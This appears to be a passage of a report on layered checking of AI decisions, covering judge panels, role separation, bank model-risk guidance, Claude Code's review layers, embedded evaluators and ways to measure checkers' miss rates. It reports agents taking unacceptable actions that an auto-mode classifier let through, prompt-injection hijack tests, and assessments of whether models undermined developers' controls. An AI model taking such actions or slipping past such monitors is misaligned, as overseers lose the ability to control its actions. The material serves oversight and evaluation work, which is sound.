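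On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance, two models tended to send too many to code and two sent too few. When all four agreed that code could handle a condition, they were right 97% of the time. But all four chose code for only about a fifth of the conditions it could have handled.

Four models sorted 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent into those that code could check and those that needed judgement, and all four leaned towards code. All four assigned 41 conditions to code, but 7 of those needed judgement, so the unanimous verdicts were right 83% of the time. At least three of the four assigned 53 conditions to code, with 9 mistakes, which is also 83% right. Requiring the fourth vote left more conditions for human or AI judges without making the accepted answers more reliable.

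The wording of the rules probably explains the shared mistake. One rule forbids the agent from recording a customer's consent unless the customer has given it. Code that reads the consent field in the database would only confirm the agent's own claim, because the agent fills in that field, but the rule's wording makes such a check look sufficient.

Picking the most cautious model would not have solved the problem. GPT-4o wrongly assigned 1% of the judgement conditions in the regulations to code, the lowest share of the four models, but 71% of those in the agent's rules, the highest share. These percentages are uncertain because only 73 conditions came from a single agent, and a language model supplied the reference answers for the regulations. Still, the reversal was large, and a newer model that Rhodes added later assigned even more of the agent's rules to code.

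Rhodes also tried accepting a condition only if the code written for it agreed with a separate AI judge. As agreement increased across groups of conditions, the match on new cases rose from 30% to 77%, but the share of conditions that code could really settle showed no clear trend. The judge had the same blind spots as the panel, so code could agree with it by reproducing its mistakes.

Requiring fewer votes to reject can partly offset a bias that the judges share. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough to reject, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

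If each of 14 judges caught 25% of invalid feedback and they erred independently, at least eight of them, a majority, would object to only about 1% of it, and at least four would object to about 48%. A majority vote makes a panel of lenient judges even more lenient unless they tend to catch the same invalid feedback. The judges in the real panel did, so the majority vote caught more than it would have with independent judges, but the four-vote rule caught much less.

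### Votes that count the same evidence twice

A more careful way of combining verdicts can give some checkers more weight than others. The standard method extends the *Odds Law* from approvals to objections, so that each verdict multiplies the odds that the decision is good by its own ratio. It also assumes that the checkers are independent. If two of them are copies of one program, the method counts the same evidence twice and produces odds that are far too extreme.

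Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a correction for each pair of checkers. Write *J_i* as 1 if checker *i* approves and 0 if it objects. Their score, the logarithm of the odds that the decision is good, is

*b*₀ + Σ *a_i J_i* + Σ *b_ij J_i J_j*,

where the last sum runs over all pairs. If a pair tends to vote together equally strongly on good and bad decisions, its *b_ij* is zero. The formula then reduces to a weighted vote, though one whose parameters have to allow for the dependence. If the pair votes together more on one kind of decision, the agreement is itself evidence.

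A simple vote can miss information in how strongly checkers agree. As an extreme case, suppose each checker approves half of good decisions and half of bad ones, so a single verdict is uninformative. But most checkers vote the same way on a bad decision, whether to approve or reject it, and split about evenly on a good one. With enough checkers, a combiner could identify bad decisions almost perfectly from how strongly the checkers agree. The standard method would get no information from the same verdicts, because it considers each checker separately.

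The correction also helped with six real models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Claude. Balasubramanian and colleagues had them judge whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was correct.

| Accuracy | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 79% |
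| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These are large gains for a method that learns only from the verdicts, without the correct answers. But it needs many verdicts, since the best results used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. The theory also describes an ideal combiner that uses the true dependence between judges, while the combiner in the experiments used an estimate.

No such method can catch an error that produces the same verdicts as a correct decision. Suppose every checker approves 900 good refunds and 4 bad ones. The combiner receives the same verdicts for all 904, so it has to approve them all or refuse them all. It could be adjusted to place less confidence in unanimous approvals, but working out how much less would require correct answers for some of them.

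Correct answers can repair the total even when they can't repair each verdict. If a judge approves a share *v* of good outputs and catches a share *c* of bad ones, and a share *q* of the outputs are good, the share it approves is

*qv* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*).

If a judge with a *v* of 96% and a *c* of 25% approves 90% of a model's outputs, therefore, only about 71% of the model's outputs are good. Jain and colleagues estimated *v* and *c* from human labels for five models, then predicted the quality of another. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule. They assume that a judge's rates stay the same from one producer to the next, which is risky because the miss rates that Rajput and colleagues measured varied a lot between producers. The correction also doesn't identify which approved outputs are bad.

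### The combiner can fail too

Some program has to collect the verdicts and apply the rule. If a bug makes it pay every refund, it doesn't matter how many checkers object. Engineers' calculations for voting systems often leave out this kind of failure. Torres-Echeverria observes that the usual formula for an M-out-of-N system describes the channels plus a perfect voter.

Missing verdicts often cause problems. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of verdicts were unusable, often because a judge had not followed the required format. Repairing most of them cut the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8, without changing the judges. Someone has to decide whether a missing verdict counts as approval. Most industrial safety systems treat a missing signal as an objection, because they are designed to shut down the plant if they lose power.

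The number of voters a system needs to tolerate faulty ones depends on how they can fail. Suppose up to *f* voters may give any answer, and the rest all give the correct one. With a trusted combiner, 2*f* + 1 voters are enough, because the correct ones still form a majority. If faulty voters can only fail to answer, *f* + 1 are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct.

Schneider (1990) explains in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services* that a system with a single combiner can't be fault-tolerant, because the combiner's failure alone can produce a wrong result. One solution is to copy both the combiner and the device it controls. Schneider's example is an aircraft wing flap with several actuators, each driven by its own voter. The flap moves in the direction that most of the actuators push. Another solution is to have the part that uses the result count the votes. If the shop's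 payment program counts the approvals itself, the combiner adds no new point of failure, because a faulty payment program could already pay the wrong people.

Without a trusted combiner, the voters have to exchange messages and reach the same result themselves. This is harder because a faulty voter can send different messages to different voters. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine a commander who sends an order to two lieutenants. One lieutenant receives the order "attack", but the other tells him that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the other is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases.

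Adding a fourth member solves this. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two correct versions. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants compare the same three orders and reach the same conclusion. Lamport and colleagues prove that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so tolerating two takes seven members, compared with five when there is a trusted combiner. The higher number applies when members can misreport what others told them. If members can sign messages with signatures that nobody can forge, they can agree on an order however many are faulty, although a vote still needs enough honest voters to produce a good decision.

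These guarantees suit copies of a program on separate machines, where a typical fault is a broken processor and the working copies all produce the same output. AI checkers can all be working properly and still make the same mistake. Under the 2*f* + 1 rule, Kohli's nine judges could tolerate four faulty members, but all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions.

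## Who should hold which checking role?

However the refund shop combines its checkers' verdicts, someone has to write the rules they apply, test whether they work, and decide when to switch off automatic refunds. If one team does all three, it can approve its own mistakes at every stage, no matter how many checkers it runs.

### Six roles and fifteen pairs

Layered checking involves six roles: producing decisions, checking them, writing the checker's rules, validating the checker, auditing the whole arrangement, and holding the power to stop it. In the shop, the language model proposes refunds and the rules program checks them. A policy manager decides what the rules program should refuse. A tester validates the program by measuring how many bad refunds it catches. The accountant audits everything, including whether the tester ran the tests and whether anyone acted on the results. The head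 of finance can suspend all automatic refunds, whereas a gate can refuse only the refund it is checking.

Six roles make 15 pairs, and each pair creates a different problem when one party holds both.

| One party holds | What can go wrong in the shop |
|---|---|
| Producing and checking | The error that led to a bad refund also gets it approved |
| Producing and writing the rules | The team that runs the refund model relaxes a rule because the model keeps breaking it |
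| Producing and validating | The team tests the checker only on mistakes it already knows its model makes |
| Producing and auditing | The team chooses which of its own refunds the audit examines |
| Producing and stopping | A team with a target for fast refunds has to decide to miss it |
| Checking and writing the rules | A reviewer who finds a case awkward changes the rule instead of refusing the refund |
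| Checking and validating | The checker's own approvals count as proof that it approves the right refunds |
| Checking and auditing | The audit covers refunds that reached the checker and overlooks any that went round it |
| Checking and stopping | A broken checker that approves everything never triggers a stop |
| Writing the rules and validating | The tests show that the program follows the rules, including the wrong ones |
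| Writing the rules and auditing | The audit counts every refund that follows the rules as correct |
| Writing the rules and stopping | The manager can't suspend refunds without admitting that the rules were bad |
| Validating and auditing | Nobody finds out that the tester skipped half the tests |
| Validating and stopping | The tester plays down a bad result because reporting it would mean closing the service |
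| Auditing and stopping | An accountant who decided in March to keep refunds running has to judge that decision in April |

Pairs that include the producer are probably the most dangerous, because the producer usually gains most from a lenient check. The power to stop is easier to arrange, since several parties can hold it at once. If the tester, the accountant and the head of finance can each suspend refunds, only one of them has to notice a problem. This will lead to some needless suspensions. The team whose work caused a suspension should not be able to lift it alone.

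Few shops can find six separate parties. With three people, one could run the refund model, another could write the checker's rules, and the third could validate the checker and audit the rest. The second and third could both stop refunds. Nobody would check the third person's work, so the shop might pay an outside accountant to review it once a year.

Separating the roles removes conflicts of interest, but it doesn't make people's errors independent. A tester who takes every test case from the policy manager's rule book will miss whatever the rule book leaves out.

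### Developers, validators and auditors in banks

Banks use statistical models to score borrowers, price loans and flag suspicious payments, and they commonly split the work on a model among three groups. Developers build the model. Validators examine whether it performs as expected and where it stops being reliable. Internal auditors assess how well the bank manages its models overall. A fraud-scoring model that can block payments is itself a checker, so its developers are writing the checker's rules and its validators are doing a second-order check.

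US regulators describe these jobs in the Federal Reserve's April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Validation covers the model's design, assumptions and data, and compares its outputs with what later happened. That comparison supplies the outside evidence that the refund shop's log lacked. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely in the meantime. Internal audit evaluates whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether the bank follows its own policies, generally without repeating the validation.

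The guidance centres on *effective challenge*, which it defines as critical analysis by objective experts who also bring about changes. These experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to force a change. All three are necessary. A developer's close friend may be too kind, an outsider may not understand the mathematics, and managers can ignore an expert who has no standing. The last problem occurred in Robodebt, which went ahead even though in-house lawyers had doubts about averaging in 2014.

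Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk from all their models, including shared assumptions, data and methods that could make several go wrong at once. A bank that validates each model separately could easily miss this common-cause problem.

### What changed in April 2026

For 15 years the main US document on this subject was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Federal Reserve developed the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. SR 26-2 also supersedes a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on model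 risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes the new approach as more principles-based.

SR 26-2 sets fairly loose requirements for independence. It warns of conflicts of interest when the development and validation groups have different incentives, but it does not forbid developers to validate their own models. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management.

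An organisation chart proves little about whether two departments make the same mistakes. But an examiner can see from the chart in a few minutes whether a validator reports to the head of development, while judging the rigour of a review means redoing part of it. A bank under pressure to launch a product can also convince itself that a friendly review was rigorous much more easily than it can convince itself that two people checked a model when only one did. For an important model, it seems sensible to require separation and also test the rigour of the review.

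The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing quickly. It excludes simple rule-based software too. If the refund shop were a large bank, the guidance would cover its fraud model, assuming that is an ordinary statistical model, but not the language model that proposes refunds or the rules program that checks them. For tools it doesn't cover, the guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls based on their own risk management practices.

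### Later guidance on generative and agentic AI

Regulators have since begun to fill this gap, though only with guidance for examiners. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state regulators had published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

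On 4 November the OCC followed with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, adopted after a recent executive order. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

The framework bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with worse consequences may warrant more independent validation and more direct human oversight. The framework also distinguishes controls, oversight and assurance, which is close to the difference between a gate and a second-order check. It puts internal audit and independent challenge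 under assurance, which is meant to provide evidence that the controls keep working.

But this framework doesn't require banks to separate any of the roles either. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new expectations for banks, and the independence of their work on AI may vary with the possible consequences, how fast the system changes and how much it relies on outside suppliers. Reliance on suppliers matters because many banks buy their language models. Under the April guidance, a bank should still understand a vendor's model and monitor its performance, even if the vendor doesn't share the code, data or methods behind it. A validator who can't see inside the model has to rely more on testing its outputs.

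### How the Claude Code team reviews code

No regulator tells software teams who should review what. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code team divides the work. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code, and the team now has machines do most of the reading in code review.

Each change goes through several layers.

| Layer | What happens | Who or what does it |
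|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session | Programs and Claude |
| Required tests | The change has to build and pass tests on several platforms, or it can't merge | Programs |
| Code review | Agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding; open findings block the merge | Claude |
| Security review | A separate review, whose open findings also block the merge | Claude |
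| Approval | A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one or two | A classifier, then people |
| Merge queue | The checks run again with the change added to the latest version of the code | Programs |
| Release | Anthropic's staff use the change first, and then it reaches customers gradually | Staff and customers |
| Rollback | The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble, and can switch a feature off or reverse the change | People |

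Anthropic has changed its position on human approval of code changes. When the company launched its automated reviewer, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approving a change as "still a human call". The Claude Code team now wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author.

Whether an author counts as a second party depends on who produced the work. If Claude wrote the code, the author is a separate checker only if they read it carefully. Even then, an author who asked for the change and wants it released has some of the producer's motives.

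The classifier decides how much human checking a change gets, which makes its role unusually powerful. If it wrongly puts a dangerous change in the lowest tier, no person has to approve that change, however good the human reviewers are. It therefore needs validating as carefully as any gate, preferably by having people review a sample of the changes it let through without human approval. The team limits the possible damage by always requiring a person to approve changes to some parts of the code. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a post by a programmer who writes as paddo (2026), lists these parts as billing, the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines, and the files that control the automated tests.

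The last item is a good example of separating roles, because an agent that could change the test files without a person's approval would be writing both the code and the rules for checking it. The team also never counts an agent's approval as a person's.

### What the fall in reverted changes shows

The team judges the process mainly by how often it has to *revert* a change, or undo it after merging. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. Wang reports that the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing reverts or incidents.

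The team reverted a smaller share of its changes, but the number of bad changes that got through may not have fallen. For example, if the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5%, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, reverts would rise from 50 to 60. The actual total may have gone up or down, since the team reports only that merges grew by more, and the reverted share fell by more, than in this example.

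Reverts also track noticed mistakes better than they track all mistakes. A change that crashes the program will probably be reverted the same day. A change that opens a security hole may stay for months, and it counts as a success until somebody finds the hole. The team also sometimes fixes a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. If it did this more often in September than in June, the share of changes reverted would have fallen without any improvement in the code.

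The models, the size of a typical change and the review process itself probably all changed over the four months, among other things, so the result can't be credited to the process alone. Still, if moving the reading to machines had caused many more obvious failures per change, the share would very likely have risen. The figure is much weaker evidence about faults that are slow to appear, which a careful human reader might be most useful for catching.

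### Every AI reviewer is Claude

paddo's main criticism is that the agents that look for bugs, the agents that vote on them and the security reviewer are all Claude, and that Claude also writes most of the code. If Claude has a blind spot, adding more Claudes to the vote won't remove it.

In paddo's tests on real changes, models tended to repeat their mistakes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. Using a different model did not always help, since on another change no model from any company passed.

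paddo also has a second model, from OpenAI, xAI or Google, review changes after Claude. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, 51 of these second reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed. Of the 51, 45 found at least one bug that held up on checking, and 29 found a serious one. In one case Claude had passed code that counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and two other models each found the bug on their own.

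These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the sample is effectively much smaller than 51. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. paddo also acknowledges that Claude's reviews ran at a medium effort setting. Some code changed between the two reviews, so some bugs may have been new, and a small model extracted the counts from the reports with only spot checks.

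The log also doesn't show how many of these bugs another Claude review would have found, which would settle the argument. As in Song's experiment, the second model may have helped because it was better rather than because it was different. Here, any second review might also have helped.

The roles in paddo's arrangement are also a problem, because the model that produced the code makes the final decision on objections to it. Claude decides which of the other models' findings are real and rejects about a quarter of them. Many of those are probably false alarms that would waste the author's time. But if Claude missed a bug because it misunderstood the code, it may reject a correct report for the same reason. A test that reproduces the reported bug would be a better way to check the report, since the result doesn't depend on Claude's assessment.

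The Claude Code team's other layers address part of the criticism. The required tests run the code, so they can catch a bug that every Claude reviewer misses. They are less reliable at this if Claude also wrote the tests from the same misunderstanding. People approve the riskier changes. Staff use each change before customers do, and rollback limits the harm from faults that become apparent.

But when the classifier lets a change through without human review, Claude's judgement is the main defence against faults that pass the tests and cause no visible trouble. One such fault, recorded in paddo's log, let one user read another's files. A review by another company's model costs little, so the team could try it on a random half of these changes and count the faults it finds.

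According to paddo, the team also validates its reviewer by turning each past incident into a test case, which paddo does not do. The team drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise the score on these tests. This gives the team evidence from outside the reviewer, though only about errors that somebody eventually noticed. The team also stops each review after three rounds, because the rounds could otherwise continue indefinitely.

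### When the law asks for two people

The Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether zero, one or two people check a decision. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum in advance for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

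These requirements resemble effective challenge, except that the two people must check "separately" rather than independently, which is a weaker condition. The Act's preamble allows the two people to come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. They are also likely to make the same errors, because a false match usually involves someone who looks like the wanted person, and a close resemblance can fool both checkers.

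The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are some of the fields where a wrong match can do the most harm.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, along with the other requirements for this class of high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Organisations planning around the rule can find the current date in the latest version of the Act.

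### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that trains AI models can fill all six roles with its own staff. Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave part of the auditing role to outsiders who work inside each company. Both had joined a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, including by holding no shares in the company they evaluate. METR publishes the results of its risk assessments, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive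 findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own terms. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI. The details for those two come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the Apollo statements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

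| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Publishes its results, with no veto for Anthropic | Has editorial control of its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Publishes two reports |
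| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | It may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | It may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended heavily on what it removed | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

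### What redaction leaves for the reader

The first large test of these rights came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

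That is a plausible reason, since a report on how to speed up AI research could itself do harm. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't tell whether METR chose the right one. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

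METR is still better placed than the Commonwealth Ombudsman was with Robodebt, because it saw the evidence that Anthropic later removed from the public version.

One of OpenAI's terms comes closer to the Ombudsman's position. Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. An attestation has some value because it puts the company's name to a statement that might later prove false. But requiring one also lets the company choose which of its employees' statements readers see. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

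OpenAI's terms with Transluce are better in one respect. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Although the public may not see all the findings, some people with authority over the company's managers will.

### Who controls the evaluators' access

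The right to publish is of little use to an evaluator without enough access. Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz makes the same complaint but considers the four evaluators credible and the work valuable.

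By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of Apollo's work. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, who says OpenAI now limits the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Apollo had planned to assess, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls during use inside the company. It couldn't support a claim about that from training records alone. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers are concerned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

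Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make the models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well be useful, but if Goodfire later audited the models it had helped repair, it would be judging its own advice.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a post published before METR's team moved in. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

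The complaint about independence may be less serious than it looks, because METR disclosed how much evidence Anthropic removed, and a captured evaluator would probably have kept that quiet. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. By the banks' standard of effective challenge, METR has the expertise and at least some independence, but its standing depends on what it can publish and on whether Anthropic listens. A bank can't remove its regulator's examiners if it dislikes their findings. If METR concluded that Anthropic should stop training a model, it could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic would still decide whether to stop.

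## How can you tell whether a checker is working?

Even with full access, an evaluator needs a way to find a checker's mistakes. The tester at the refund shop can't find them from the rules program's log, because the log can be identical in a good month and a bad one. The tester could try other methods, though each misses some mistakes: planting known errors, re-examining some of the refunds the program approved, asking for several verdicts on one case, waiting to see how decisions turn out, or setting an alarm for when the program stops refusing anything.

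### Refused cases contain no misses

Refusals are the easiest decisions to re-examine, since there are few of them. Suppose the accountant goes through all 30 of a month's refusals and finds that every one was correct. The catch rate is

correct refusals / (correct refusals + misses),

so the accountant now knows the top of the fraction and nothing about the misses, all of which are among the approvals. The catch rate could be 100% or 10%.

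An outside test of Claude Code's auto mode shows how misleading refusals can be. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the test used 128 scenarios built from four routine jobs, such as cleaning up code branches and restarting a service. The agent took 253 actions, which a Claude model labelled with some human verification.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
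| Unacceptable actions | 27 | 115 |
| Acceptable actions | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode allowed 81% of the unacceptable actions, but a reviewer who looked only at the 49 actions it blocked would find 22 false alarms and might conclude that it was too strict. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%, which implies that 51 of the 115 misses never reached it, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through unexamined. A sample from the classifier's log would have left those misses out. For the same reason, the accountant should sample from all the refunds the shop paid, not just the ones the rules program approved.

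Judging a checker only by whether its refusals are correct also rewards it for refusing less. OpenAI accepted a modest drop in the share of bugs its code reviewer finds in exchange for fewer false alarms, because users bypass a tool that raises too many. That trade is reasonable if somebody measures both effects, but a team that only checks whether the flagged bugs are real will see the drop in false alarms and overlook the additional missed bugs.

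### Sampling what the checker approved

Suppose the accountant picks 300 of the year's approved refunds at random, compares them with outside records and finds 6 bad ones. That is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. With 970 approvals a month, the program could be missing from 9 to 42 bad refunds a month. If it also correctly refuses 30 a month, its catch rate is between 42% and 77%. The range is wide despite all that work because only 6 of the 300 files were bad.

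The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions. Wang reports that changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. A random sample of 300 changes would be about 12% of a day's changes in May and 1% in September, but it would estimate the share of bad changes almost equally well in both months.

The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known odds. paddo's log of second reviews shows that Claude misses serious bugs, but not how often, because the reviewed changes weren't a random sample. The shop can check risky cases more often if it records each case's chance of being picked. For example, it could check a random half of refunds over £200 and a random one in 50 of the rest. To estimate the bad refunds in each group, it would multiply the number it finds by 2 in the first group and by 50 in the second.

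### Planting known errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that a tester plants among real cases to see whether the checker catches it. The tester knows that every planted case is bad, so no effort goes into reviewing good ones. If the tester plants 50 bad refunds and the program refuses 30, the catch rate for refunds like these is between 46% and 72%, a narrower range than the accountant got from 300 files.

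A checker can catch every planted error and still miss others. If its true miss rate is *m*, it catches all of *n* independent planted errors with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. This probability falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the approximate 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

| Seeded errors, all caught | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
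| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To support a claim that a checker misses less than 1% of errors, a tester needs to seed about 300 errors, and the checker must catch all of them. If it misses one, the tester needs about 470 in total.

The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against 72 hidden scenarios involving attempts to hijack the agent through outside text. The company ran each scenario ten times on each of three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. Dividing 3 by 720 gives an upper bound of 0.4%, but ten attempts at one scenario are close to repeats. Counting each scenario once gives 3/72, or about 4%.

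Even that bound is for the agent and auto mode together. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded, so we would expect less than one success in 720 attempts even with no checker. The result is good news for users, but it hardly tests the checker, because the agents had already resisted nearly all the attacks.

When a checker misses some errors, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of its miss rate. Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% miss rate for overeager actions on 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It measured the 5.7% miss rate for data leaks on 1,000 artificial cases, where the range is about 4% to 7%.

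### Fake bombs and broken programs

Airports routinely plant errors to test their baggage screeners. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a bomb or other weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes the UK's regulated version for cabin baggage, which the company has supported for over 20 years.

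Because the test runs during ordinary work, it can show when screeners get worse. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of checkpoint screeners with a heavy workload. Their detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster. Anthropic's paid testers also got worse, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A supervisor who planted errors only at the start of a shift would overestimate how well screeners perform over the whole shift.

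Scores for individual screeners are harder to get right. A screener who has caught ten out of ten fake bombs may be excellent, or may still miss a quarter of them over a longer run. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough data for each person and using a large library of images that represents the real threats. It also recommends allowing for the difficulty of each image, which depends on the item, its angle, whatever overlaps it and how cluttered the bag is.

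Planting threats can also change the screeners' performance it is meant to measure. QinetiQ lists greater vigilance as a benefit, so screeners who expect fake bombs may do better than those who don't. This is good for security, but an airport that stopped the tests could not assume that the old scores still applied.

In software, the checker is often a set of automated tests, and programmers can seed errors by *mutation testing*. A tool makes one small change to a working program and runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the altered program, or "mutant". If they all pass, the tests may have a gap. For example, the tool might change the shop's rule that a refund must be "no more than the price" to "less than the price". A test with a £30 refund on a £40 kettle passes under both rules, so only a test with a refund of exactly £40 catches the change.

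CrowdStrike's 12 fixed test cases would have failed this kind of check, because a mutant that supplied 20 values instead of 21 would have passed them all, as the real fault did.

A mutation testing tool can easily produce thousands of mutants, but their number is not a measure of quality. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them and somebody has to remove them. If the programmer forgot a rule entirely, there is no line of code to mutate. Zhang recommends the same general approach for AI agents that work with databases, advising designers to "fault-inject the verifiers".

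### Are planted errors too easy?

A checker may catch random planted errors but miss the ones its producer makes, because it can share the producer's blind spots. Han therefore insists on testing checkers with the producer's own errors. In Tsui's study, which Han cites, 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors.

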